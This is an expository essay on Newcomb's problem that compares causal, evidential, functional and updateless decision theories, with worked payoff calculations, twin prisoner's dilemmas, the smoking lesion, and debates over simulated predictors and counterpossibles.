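# Acausal reasoning about predictors, and whether forecasting a prediction of oneself changes behaviour

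## The two-box game, causal and evidential reasoning, and the word "acausal"

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about making a choice that someone has already predicted. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the money inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

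| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two-box game matters in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, because two principles that normally agree give opposite advice about it. It is also the standard example of a predicted-choice game, a decision whose payoffs depend on an earlier prediction of the choice.

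### Where the problem came from

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the two-box game in 1960. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* (2026), he was thinking about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, yet both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Newcomb never published his puzzle, but he often discussed it, including with the physicist Gregory Benford. Wolpert and Benford (2010) report in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. He did not insist that the predictor be perfect.

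The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of the puzzle from the mathematician Martin Kruskal at a cocktail party, "the most consequential party I have attended", as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes him. Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) first put the puzzle in print. Martin Gardner devoted his July 1973 *Scientific American* column to it, and so many readers wrote in that he asked Nozick to go through the letters. Nozick's comments make up most of Gardner's follow-up column of March 1974, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that no such predictor could exist, and five recommended cheating. These readers are not a representative sample, but the disagreement was clearly not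 limited to philosophers.

### Dominance against expectation

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has finished, so the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, so it "dominates" one-boxing, and a rational agent does not pick a dominated option.

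Dominance reasoning can fail, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who concludes that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His reasoning is wrong because studying makes passing more likely. Comparing acts separately in each possible state, here passing or failing, is valid only if the states are independent of the act.

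One-boxers say that Newcomb's problem breaks the same rule. The predictor is usually right, so a full box is far more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing. They would rather compute what to expect from each act. An agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque one empty and leave with $1,000, while an agent who takes one will almost certainly leave with a million. Sorting the same four payoffs by whether the predictor was right makes the point visible:

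| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Here neither row dominates, and the left-hand column is the probable one.

Whether dominance applies therefore depends on what "independent" means. Nozick considered the view that dominance applies only where the states are *probabilistically* independent of the acts, but he gave it up because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and mildly prefers graduate school. Choosing it would be evidence that S is his father and that he himself will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball in order to avoid that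 evidence, since the choice can't change who his father is. Dominance can therefore apply even when the states depend probabilistically on the acts, and it fails to apply only if the act *influences* the state.

This is a good argument, but Nozick saw its limits. A clear case doesn't settle an unclear one just by resembling it, and anyone who offers the parallel must explain why one case is so much harder than the other. He also allowed that the disease case may seem to lack the self-reference in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction is about the deliberation the player is engaged in. The same requirement to explain the difference applies to parallels offered by the other side. One of Gardner's readers declared the game equivalent to one in which the human moves first and openly, and this equivalence would settle the matter if anyone could show it.

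### The two formulas

Philosophers have since turned the two arguments into general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by how good an outcome the agent should expect, *given that* the agent does it. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an act by what it can bring about, holding fixed whatever it cannot affect. Write A for an act, S for a state of the world that the act cannot affect, and u(A, S) for the payoff when the two combine. Then:

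EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Both formulas sum over the possible states and differ only in how they weight each payoff. EDT uses the probability of the state conditional on the act, and CDT uses the unconditional probability of the state. The causal formula has several versions. Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain". David Lewis summed over complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act. These versions agree in Newcomb's problem because the forecast would have been the same whichever act the agent performed.

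*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses notation that may be more familiar to readers who know some statistics. An EDT agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among those who in fact do a, and a CDT agent maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do a. The two quantities differ in the same way that a correlation differs from a treatment effect.

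To put numbers in, let R be the predictor's accuracy: the probability that the forecast matches the choice, given either choice. Suppose R = 0.9. For EDT,

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

and one-boxing wins easily. For CDT the agent needs a probability p that the opaque box is full, whatever the agent now does:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

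U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of p, and R does not appear at all.

A CDT agent can foresee the likely result. If it is sure it will two-box and trusts the predictor, it should set p at 0.1 and expect $101,000, the same figure EDT gives for two-boxing. Many of Gardner's correspondents thought the dominance argument was an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that its proponents expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. The most common complaint against CDT is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the game rewards irrational people, and that a two-boxer who faced an empty box did as well as anyone could have done with that box.

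### How accurate the predictor has to be

The predictor can be far worse than 90% accurate before EDT and CDT agree. Let M be the prize that may be in the opaque box and K the visible one. EDT favours one box when

R × M > K + (1 − R) × M

Collecting the terms in R gives 2RM > M + K, and so

R > ½ + K / (2M)

With M = $1,000,000 and K = $1,000, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a fair coin. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. If the opaque prize is 100 times the visible one, the threshold is 0.505; at ten times it is 0.55, and at twice it is 0.75. If the two prizes are equal, no accuracy is high enough to make one-boxing strictly better.

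The derivation assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. If not, M and K should stand for the utilities of the prizes, and the threshold changes. William Riker, a political scientist who wrote to Gardner, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick answered that two people who agree on every ordinary gamble, and so value money alike, might still choose differently in the two-box game.

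The derivation also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If the accuracies are instead r₁ for one-boxers and r₂ for two-boxers, the condition becomes r₁ + r₂ > 1 + K/M, or 1.001 with the usual prizes. A predictor can have high overall accuracy and still fail this condition. Suppose 99% of players take one box and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. The predictor is right 99% of the time, but r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 0. The opaque box is always full, so EDT agrees with CDT that one should take both boxes.

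### What makes a case a real Newcomb problem

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) sets out the conditions more fully than most, listing thirteen. Many are routine assumptions, such as that players care only about the money, that nobody's choice affects a later round, and that some players really do choose each way. Three of the other conditions matter most.

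**The predictor fills the boxes before deliberation ends.** Neal wants the agent to have ample time to think after the contents are fixed. If the agent's thinking could still reach the predictor, talking oneself into one-boxing would help *cause* the million to be there, and doing so would be consistent with CDT. Some of Gardner's readers saw this and said they would try hard to settle on one box if the predictor was still watching, but would take both if the prediction came before they had ever considered the problem. A few hoped to settle on one box and then switch at the last minute, but Nozick remarked that this underestimated the predictor.

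**The agent cannot see the prediction.** If the agent knew what was in the opaque box, the only decision left would be whether to take the $1,000, at least on the usual formulas.

**Nothing the agent knows about itself changes R.** This one is easy to miss. In symbols, if B is everything the agent knows, then

P(forecast correct | A, B) = R for both acts.

B includes the agent's home town, a first inclination towards one box, and the arguments the agent has just remembered. Neal uses a vignette from Viger, Hefer and Viger to show how a case can resemble Newcomb's problem but not be one because of what B contains. An oracle who is right 99% of the time has asked a contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty.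 She can then expect next to nothing from one-boxing, so EDT also recommends taking both.

The third condition also explains why so many authors want a nearly infallible predictor when the formula requires an accuracy of only 0.5005. An agent can easily suspect that he is among the cases the predictor gets wrong if it is right nine times in ten, but this is much harder to believe if it is right 99.99% of the time.

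People disagree about whether any real situation meets all the conditions. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has called the problem science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal argues that a predictor using only statistical differences between groups of people could be accurate enough for the theories to recommend different choices. People who think the problem has real counterparts also point to medical cases, where one underlying condition causes both a behaviour and an illness, and to prisoner's dilemmas between people who think alike.

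Wolpert and Benford argue, more radically, that the problem combines two different games. In the first, the predictor fixes how the forecast depends on the choice, P(forecast | choice), and the agent sets only the probability of each choice. The agent does best by taking one box. In the second, the agent fixes how the choice depends on the forecast, making the choice independent of it, and the predictor sets only the probability of each forecast. The agent then does best by taking both boxes. They prove that nobody can play both games at once. If the forecasts are better than chance for either choice, the agent's choice can be independent of them only if the agent is certain to choose one particular way.

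The mathematics is correct, but it does not remove the problem. Neal replies that the second game leaves out the defining feature, a predictor with some skill, and that a forecast can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally. This seems right. The standard description includes a statistical link and rules out a causal one, without contradiction. The problem is which of these two facts should guide the choice.

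### "Acausal", and why it does not mean backwards in time

Much of the later work on this question comes from the rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, their best-known writer, posted on Newcomb's problem in January 2008, and forum members have discussed it ever since. Rationalists usually call the predictor Omega, which LessWrong defines as a hypothetical superintelligence whose predictions are perfect or almost perfect. In LessWrong's *Newcomb’s Problem*, Omega is an alien who has run the game 67 times without error and has already left. The decision theories developed in this community, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), both favour taking one box.

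The community uses "acausal" to describe a link between a choice and something the choice cannot cause, such as a past prediction or what a copy of oneself does in another room. Acausal reasoning means letting one's choice depend on such a link. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes a more exotic case, in which two agents who can never interact, perhaps because one lives in the other's future, still cooperate by predicting each other well. EDT allows acausal reasoning, but CDT does not.

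A common cause is enough to make the agent's choice evidence about what is in the box. On Monday the predictor examines the agent's character and habits of thought and fills the box accordingly. On Tuesday the same character and habits produce the choice. Both causal chains run forwards in time from the same start. Similarly, when a coin's bias is unknown, heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads, though neither toss affects the other. The word "acausal" can wrongly suggest that the one-boxer believes a choice today affects what was put in the box yesterday. Some writers have entertained that idea, but Nozick's version of the game excludes it and one-boxing does not require it.

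Leong (2021), in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, argues that we can say the box would have been full had the agent taken only one without implying that the choice changes the past. Only one course of events is actual, and we construct the alternatives when we deliberate. We need not give an alternative the same past as the real world. The natural way to make it consistent is to adjust its past slightly so that it leads to the other choice, which leaves the actual past unchanged. A causal theorist will say that alternatives used for deciding should keep the actual past. The two sides disagree about how an agent should construct alternatives when deliberating, but they can accept exactly the same physics.

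Newcomb had a variation that is awkward for anyone who believes in backward causation. The predictor writes down a term standing for some whole number, and the agent gets the million only if the number is prime. The believer seems committed to saying that taking one box can make a number prime. Nozick supplied the believer's best answer, that the choice affects which term the predictor wrote, not whether any given number is prime. A one-boxer who reasons acausally doesn't need this defence, because she treats her choice only as evidence of what the predictor wrote.

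### Whether prediction should change a choice, and whether it does

What people do when predicted is a separate question from what an agent ought to do, though the two are easily confused. Nozick thought that if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". Neal, who like Nozick favours two boxes in such a case, thinks he was wrong about this and that many people would still take one. Their disagreement is about behaviour. EDT recommends one box at R = 0.6, because the expected payoff is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. EDT might still be the correct theory even if everyone took both boxes at that accuracy. Likewise, the 89 letters for one box against 37 for both are no evidence that one-boxing is rational.

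The normative question is whether forecasting a prediction of oneself should change one's choice. Arguments about what counts as independence, which sense of "if" to use, and whether ending up richer is a mark of rationality all bear on it. Whether such a forecast does change the choice is an empirical question, which only experiments and surveys can answer. Counting one-boxers is not enough, because a person may leave the $1,000 behind without thinking about the predictor.

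## What rationalists' decision theories tell a predicted agent, and the causal reply

The title of Yudkowsky's 2008 post on Newcomb's problem included the phrase "regret of rationality". A two-boxer feels this regret when he defends his choice as rational but still wishes he were the kind of person who takes one box. Yudkowsky thought that following a theory of rational choice should not lead to this regret. EDT avoids it, but also seems to recommend acting on correlations that most people think an agent should ignore, like the one between scholarship and the fatal gene in Nozick's example. The rationalists wanted a theory that recommends taking one box without advising against graduate school in Nozick's example.

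### From timeless decision theory to FDT

Yudkowsky's first attempt was timeless decision theory, which he wrote up in 2010. An agent that follows the theory regards itself as one instance of an abstract computation. It chooses as if it were determining the computation's output in every instance, including any copy of itself and any predictor's accurate model of it.

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, had meanwhile proposed UDT. In the discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he gives *Towards a New Decision Theory* as his first post about it. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation, and judges it by the beliefs the agent had before observing anything. This makes no difference in the two-box game, because the agent sees nothing that bears on the forecast. It matters in problems such as counterfactual mugging, where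 the agent must decide whether to pay after a coin has landed against it.

FDT is the version that the rationalists took to academic philosophers. In *New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced it as its "proposal for a general-purpose decision theory". The paper being announced was *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, in which Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued that FDT escapes the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the fullest statement of the theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. They would prefer FDT to choose policies, as UDT does, but they present a simpler version that chooses acts because the difference does not affect their examples.

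William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019 partly because many rationalists took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and the two groups had hardly discussed the theory in public.

According to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a CDT agent chooses the action with the best effects, while an FDT agent chooses the output of its algorithm that would have the best effects if every instance of that algorithm produced it.

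### The formula, and how it works on the two boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in the same notation. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, x whatever the agent has observed, and V the payoff. Then:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent applies it to the variable for its physical act, so only the effects of the act change. An FDT agent applies it to the variable for the output of its own decision procedure, given its present inputs. Anything that runs or accurately models this procedure is downstream of that output, so it changes too.

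Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and explain it with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, though neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and we would learn nothing about one by painting the other green. An FDT agent takes account of links like the shared sum but not links like the shared colour.

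With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The agent draws the graph. One arrow runs from "the output of my procedure" to "what I do", and another runs from the same output to "what the predictor forecast", because the predictor made the forecast by modelling the procedure.
2. It sets the output to one-boxing. The opaque box is now full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
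3. It sets the output to two-boxing. The box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.
4. It compares the two figures and takes one box.

EDT gives the same two figures. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 as EDT's value for one-boxing.) The accuracy threshold of 0.5005 therefore also applies to FDT, provided the predictor succeeds by modelling the agent. CDT leaves out the second arrow and holds the probability of a full box fixed, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 better.

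An FDT agent who understands its own theory knows that it will take one box, and so is 99% sure that the million is there. One might object that it should then take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent evaluates two-boxing by imagining that its procedure gives a different result, in which case the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty. The agent can therefore be confident that the box is full and still think that it would be empty if the agent took both.

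### Playing against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma, which led Newcomb to his puzzle, is also a useful case for comparing the theories. Suppose that the two players reason in exactly the same way, know this, and choose in separate rooms without communicating. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs for each player:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

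These are the payoffs of the two-box game, with the twin's move in place of the forecast. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. In the LessWrong post *One David Lewis defects on another*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) illustrates this with two identical robots, each with its own pair of boxes. A robot's opaque box holds the million only if the other robot left its own $1,000 behind. If one robot chooses on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the Tuesday robot faces Newcomb's problem.

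CDT recommends defecting because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does, so two CDT twins leave with $1,000 each. EDT recommends cooperating because cooperation is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates. FDT also recommends cooperating, but because both players are running the same procedure, which can only have one result. So an EDT agent would cooperate with anyone whose choice correlated strongly enough with its own, while an FDT agent's decision would depend on why the choices correlate.

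Lewis thought that defecting was rational. If a robot following Lewis's view defected on its twin, transhumanist_atom_understander would tell the robot that its twin would have cooperated if the robot had. The robot would answer that the twin defected and would have done so regardless. They agree that both robots defected but disagree about a counterfactual, namely what the twin would have done if the robot had cooperated. transhumanist_atom_understander points out that settling this is not like settling a disagreement about a fact.

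In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the twin case, the two players are linked as tightly as possible. You are a deterministic program. Someone copies you perfectly and gives you and the copy identical inputs, including a room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. The rooms are too far apart for any signal to travel between them before both of you have chosen.

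Carlsmith claims that you control what the copy does. If you want some words to appear on its whiteboard, you can write them on yours, for any reason or none. You can't make the two boards differ, even for a reward of ten million dollars. So one of you can't cooperate while the other defects, and you are choosing between a million dollars and a thousand.

This is an unusual sense of "control", because your choice doesn't change anything on the distant board from one state to another. Carlsmith makes the same distinction about the past. If someone copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday, the program's state on Monday already determined its output on Friday. Your choice doesn't alter that state, but you decide what the output will always have been. He thinks this sounds stranger than it is, because in a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the past, and we still think people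 can choose what to have for lunch. This relies on compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier events determine it.

He also makes the more practical complaint that a CDT agent compares acts using figures it does not itself believe. If the agent is 99% sure that its copy will defect, it values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and defecting at $11,000. But no agent in this situation should expect $10,000 from cooperating, because everyone who cooperates gets $1,000,000.

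One can object to the word "control", since the copy controls you in exactly the same sense, and it might be more natural to say that the original program controls you both. Carlsmith accepts the symmetry. I think this is a better objection to the word than to the argument. The argument depends on two claims, that if you cooperate your twin reliably does too, and that this is a good reason to cooperate. A causal theorist accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

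It also matters how closely the two choices are linked. Carlsmith considers giving the twins hats of different colours, which would probably leave their choices matched. He also considers a light that tells you that your copy has already chosen. This might break the match, because the copy saw no such light, and some people who saw it would decide that they could no longer influence the copy's choice, and defect. Two humans who merely think alike differ in many more ways, and they would need some evidence that their choices match.

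### The smoking lesion

EDT and FDT give the same advice in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. The smoking lesion, the standard objection to EDT, is meant to show where they differ. In this thought experiment, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them fatal cancer, while 1% of people without the lesion get cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and cannot tell whether it has the lesion.

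If smoking is a reliable sign of the lesion, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, as with the boxes, and recommends refraining. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't affect the agent's chance of cancer and is worth an extra $1,000.

FDT also recommends smoking. A lesion doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so the agent's graph has an arrow from its output to smoking but none to cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by imagining two offers to a CDT agent. The first would bind it, before the predictor makes the forecast, to take only one box. The second would bind it, before the cancer spreads, not to smoke. The CDT agent would accept the first offer and refuse the second, so the two problems must differ in some relevant way even by causal standards.

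The smoking lesion is not a very good test. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that the lesion presumably works by giving people an urge to smoke. An agent who notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none, so EDT recommends smoking. The defence fails only if the lesion acts through desires that the agent uses in choosing but cannot detect. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation for the agent to worry about. They conclude that the problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

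Their replacement involves termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether it is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements holds:

- there are no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- there are termites, and she will not pay.

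The letter explains all this, so once it arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, and refusing is conclusive evidence that it isn't. EDT therefore recommends paying. The tickle defence doesn't help, because paying remains evidence that the house is sound even if the homeowner knows everything about her own motives.

But paying doesn't remove any termites. If one house in a hundred is infested, people who refuse lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. People who pay lose the same $10,000, plus $1,000 in the 99% of cases where they have no termites and get a letter, for a total of $10,990. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. This seems to me a much better argument against EDT than the lesion case, and it uses the same measure, average winnings, that one-boxers use against CDT.

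### If two-boxing is rational, why aren't two-boxers rich?

Against a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this kind of comparison as their most important argument. They ask the reader to imagine a beloved daughter, and say everyone can agree it would be good news that she follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They add that it would be odd if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

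Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor decided whose opaque box to fill before anyone chose. Nearly every two-boxer faced an empty opaque box and took the most they could get, $1,000. Nearly every one-boxer faced a full one and left behind $1,000 of the $1,001,000 available. On this view, it is unfair to blame two-boxers for not taking a million dollars they were never offered.

In Gary Drescher's version, you have a friend who can see into the opaque box. This friend would always tell you that taking both boxes will leave you richer, and you can work that out without asking.

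Ian Wells develops the reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), arguing that people's winnings are evidence of their rationality only if they had the same opportunities, which one-boxers and two-boxers did not. He also constructs a different case in which, he argues, opportunities are equal and followers of EDT end up poorer. Adam Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020), a one-act philosophical play, dramatises awkward consequences of both EDT and CDT.

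Causal theorists add that a predictor can reward any way of making decisions, so getting rich from a predictor doesn't show that someone decides well. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could give millions to people who follow it and nothing to anyone else.

One-boxers have a decent answer to the alphabet example. That predictor pays people for how they decide, but the payout in Newcomb's problem depends only on what they will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whether because of evidential reasoning, FDT or a dislike of transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and they say they could not find a fair one in which FDT loses to a rival. They also admit that fairness is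 hard to define. For example, someone could punish everyone who acts like a particular FDT agent. That agent would be sure to lose, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

The answer to Wells is less satisfying. A one-boxer can say that two-boxers lacked the opportunity only because they were going to take two boxes, which is quite unlike being born poor. This is true, but it is not clear how it helps someone now facing an empty box. The predictor has left, and nothing that person does can get them the million. One-boxers do better if we average over the possible forecasts, but two-boxers do better if we hold the forecast fixed. The argument from wealth depends on averaging, and whether we should average is what the two sides were disagreeing about.

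The dominance argument for two-boxing has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that two-boxing is better "whatever the forecast" only if we imagine the act changing while the forecast stays the same. If we imagine them changing together, as FDT does, one-boxing is better. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so we can't use dominance to choose between the theories.

Many critics think that FDT answers a different question from the one in dispute. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz says its driving intuition is that we should judge a *pattern* of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, but he thinks that an irrational choice can belong to a pattern that is good for the agent. In the LessWrong discussion *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one side insists that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not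 which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. The other side replies that this wins the argument by definition.

I think the argument from wealth shows less than its supporters hope. It shows that it pays to be a one-boxer before the predictor makes the forecast, but not that one should leave the $1,000 behind afterwards. CDT implies the first point too, which is why a CDT agent would accept an early offer to bind itself. Carlsmith's copies are a harder case for CDT, because they involve only two programs and two buttons, with no predictor rewarding irrationality.

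### Crude predictors and simulated people

What EDT and CDT recommend doesn't depend on how the predictor achieves its accuracy, as long as the accuracy is the same and the agent's choice can't causally affect the forecast. Neal thinks that much of the disagreement comes from leaving the predictor's workings vague, and that the answer becomes clear once we describe the predictor concretely.

Neal starts with predictors that someone could build today. Before filling the boxes, the predictor might measure a participant's height and head size, and look up their age, school grades and place of birth. Statistical patterns in such data could make its forecasts accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, though nowhere near perfect. Neal argues that it is rational to take both boxes here, as CDT recommends. He supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, meant to be closer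 to the everyday decisions where people already reason causally. He also cites a suggestion by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that uncertainty itself may incline people towards one box, and a concrete description would reduce that effect.

Even one-boxers can feel drawn to the causal reply. Carlsmith imagines that the predictor was your great-grandfather, now long dead, who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for your eighteenth birthday. Under EDT, you should still leave the $1,000 behind, but Carlsmith feels more tempted to take it.

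FDT's recommendation is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor builds some representation of the agent and bases the forecast on it. A predictor who only looks up birthplaces and grades doesn't do this and resembles the lesion more than the twin, so an FDT agent should presumably take both boxes, in agreement with Neal. The recommendation might differ if the predictor had read the agent's essays on decision theory and worked out where they lead. Many cases fall between these two, such as a statistical forecast based on thousands of people who reasoned much as the agent does. Settling them requires a theory of "algorithmic similarity", which *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that a full specification of FDT will need.

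Neal then considers a predictor that is almost always right. He argues that it would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and perhaps any possible technology. If consciousness depends on the processing and not on what carries it out, as functionalists hold, the simulated participant would be conscious and have experiences just like a real person's. A participant who is deciding what to do therefore can't tell whether she is the real one or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

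The arithmetic is simple if there is a single, faithful simulation and both versions care about what the real participant wins. Let s be the probability that you are the simulation. Taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000 if you are the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if you are real, whatever the other version does. CDT therefore recommends one box when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

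which means when s is more than 1 in 1,001. At even odds, one-boxing is ahead by $499,500. Neal adds that if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several of them, a participant may do best by choosing at random.

If this is right, an agent who follows CDT never misses out on the million when the predictor is near-perfect, and the case that most strongly suggests one-boxing no longer counts against CDT. The argument is ingenious, but it depends on several things. Carlsmith rejects the general idea as a way of saving CDT, for four reasons.

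CDT recommends one-boxing here only if the simulation cares about the real participant. Suppose each version cares only about itself, and the predictor will shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen. Then the simulation has nothing to gain either way, the real participant gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and CDT recommends two-boxing again. Decision theorists don't usually tell agents what to want, so saying that the simulation ought to be less selfish doesn't answer the objection.

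The argument also doesn't help in the twins case, where you might know that you are the one in the blue hat and your copy is in the red one. CDT still recommends defecting, which Carlsmith thinks is crazy. Neal thinks CDT is right to recommend defecting in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, on the usual assumptions about what the players want. That view is plausible for two human strangers but harder to accept for two runs of one program.

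Carlsmith also doubts that the predictor needs a simulation. It might work from your genes, or from watching many people much like you. Neal would reply that such methods could never be almost perfect, and that you should take both boxes if the predictor is any less accurate than that. His conclusion that CDT is right in every scenario depends on no predictor being nearly infallible without running anything that could be you.

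Carlsmith's last objection is that he wants to take one box for a reason other than the chance that he is a simulation. He imagines practising against the predictor with Monopoly money as often as he likes and finding it right every time. This gives him a strong sense that one box will bring a million and two boxes a thousand, and that sense persuades him. This explains his own choice, but it doesn't show that Neal's argument fails.

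### What a program would have done if it had done something else

FDT has a more technical problem, which its inventors were the first to point out. Under FDT, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output on the same input. But a deterministic program has only one output on a given input. If the program takes one box, it cannot take two on the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible.

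Ordinary logic does not help here, because anything follows from a contradiction. If we know that two identical programs will defect, and then assume that one cooperates, we can prove that its twin would have cooperated too and that each would have received a million. We can also prove that the twin would still have defected. FDT needs the first conclusion without the second. The graph G in the formula supplies the right answer, but the formula does not explain where the agent gets the graph.

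Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from observations and experiments, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares still describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek also treats it as one of the main challenges to the theory, alongside its counterintuitive results.

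In a recent LessWrong post, *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) goes much further. She says the problem is philosophical as well as difficult, and probably not even well posed. FDT needs counterfactuals of the form "if this machine had returned y on this input", where in fact it returns something else. She thinks no such counterfactuals exist for us to discover, and concludes that FDT is ill-defined and cannot be formalised properly. Her criticism applies to the formula above, and she explicitly excludes timeless decision theory, UDT and "logical EDT" from it.

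One defence of FDT, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that people already reason this way. Mathematicians ask what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though its falsehood is a contradiction if the conjecture is true. An FDT agent needs to know how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's own output did, and humans seem to manage this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them. The agent doesn't need a theory of every impossible situation. This suggests that such reasoning can work in practice, but it doesn't really answer jessicata, since people can reason fluently with a notion that turns out to have no precise meaning.

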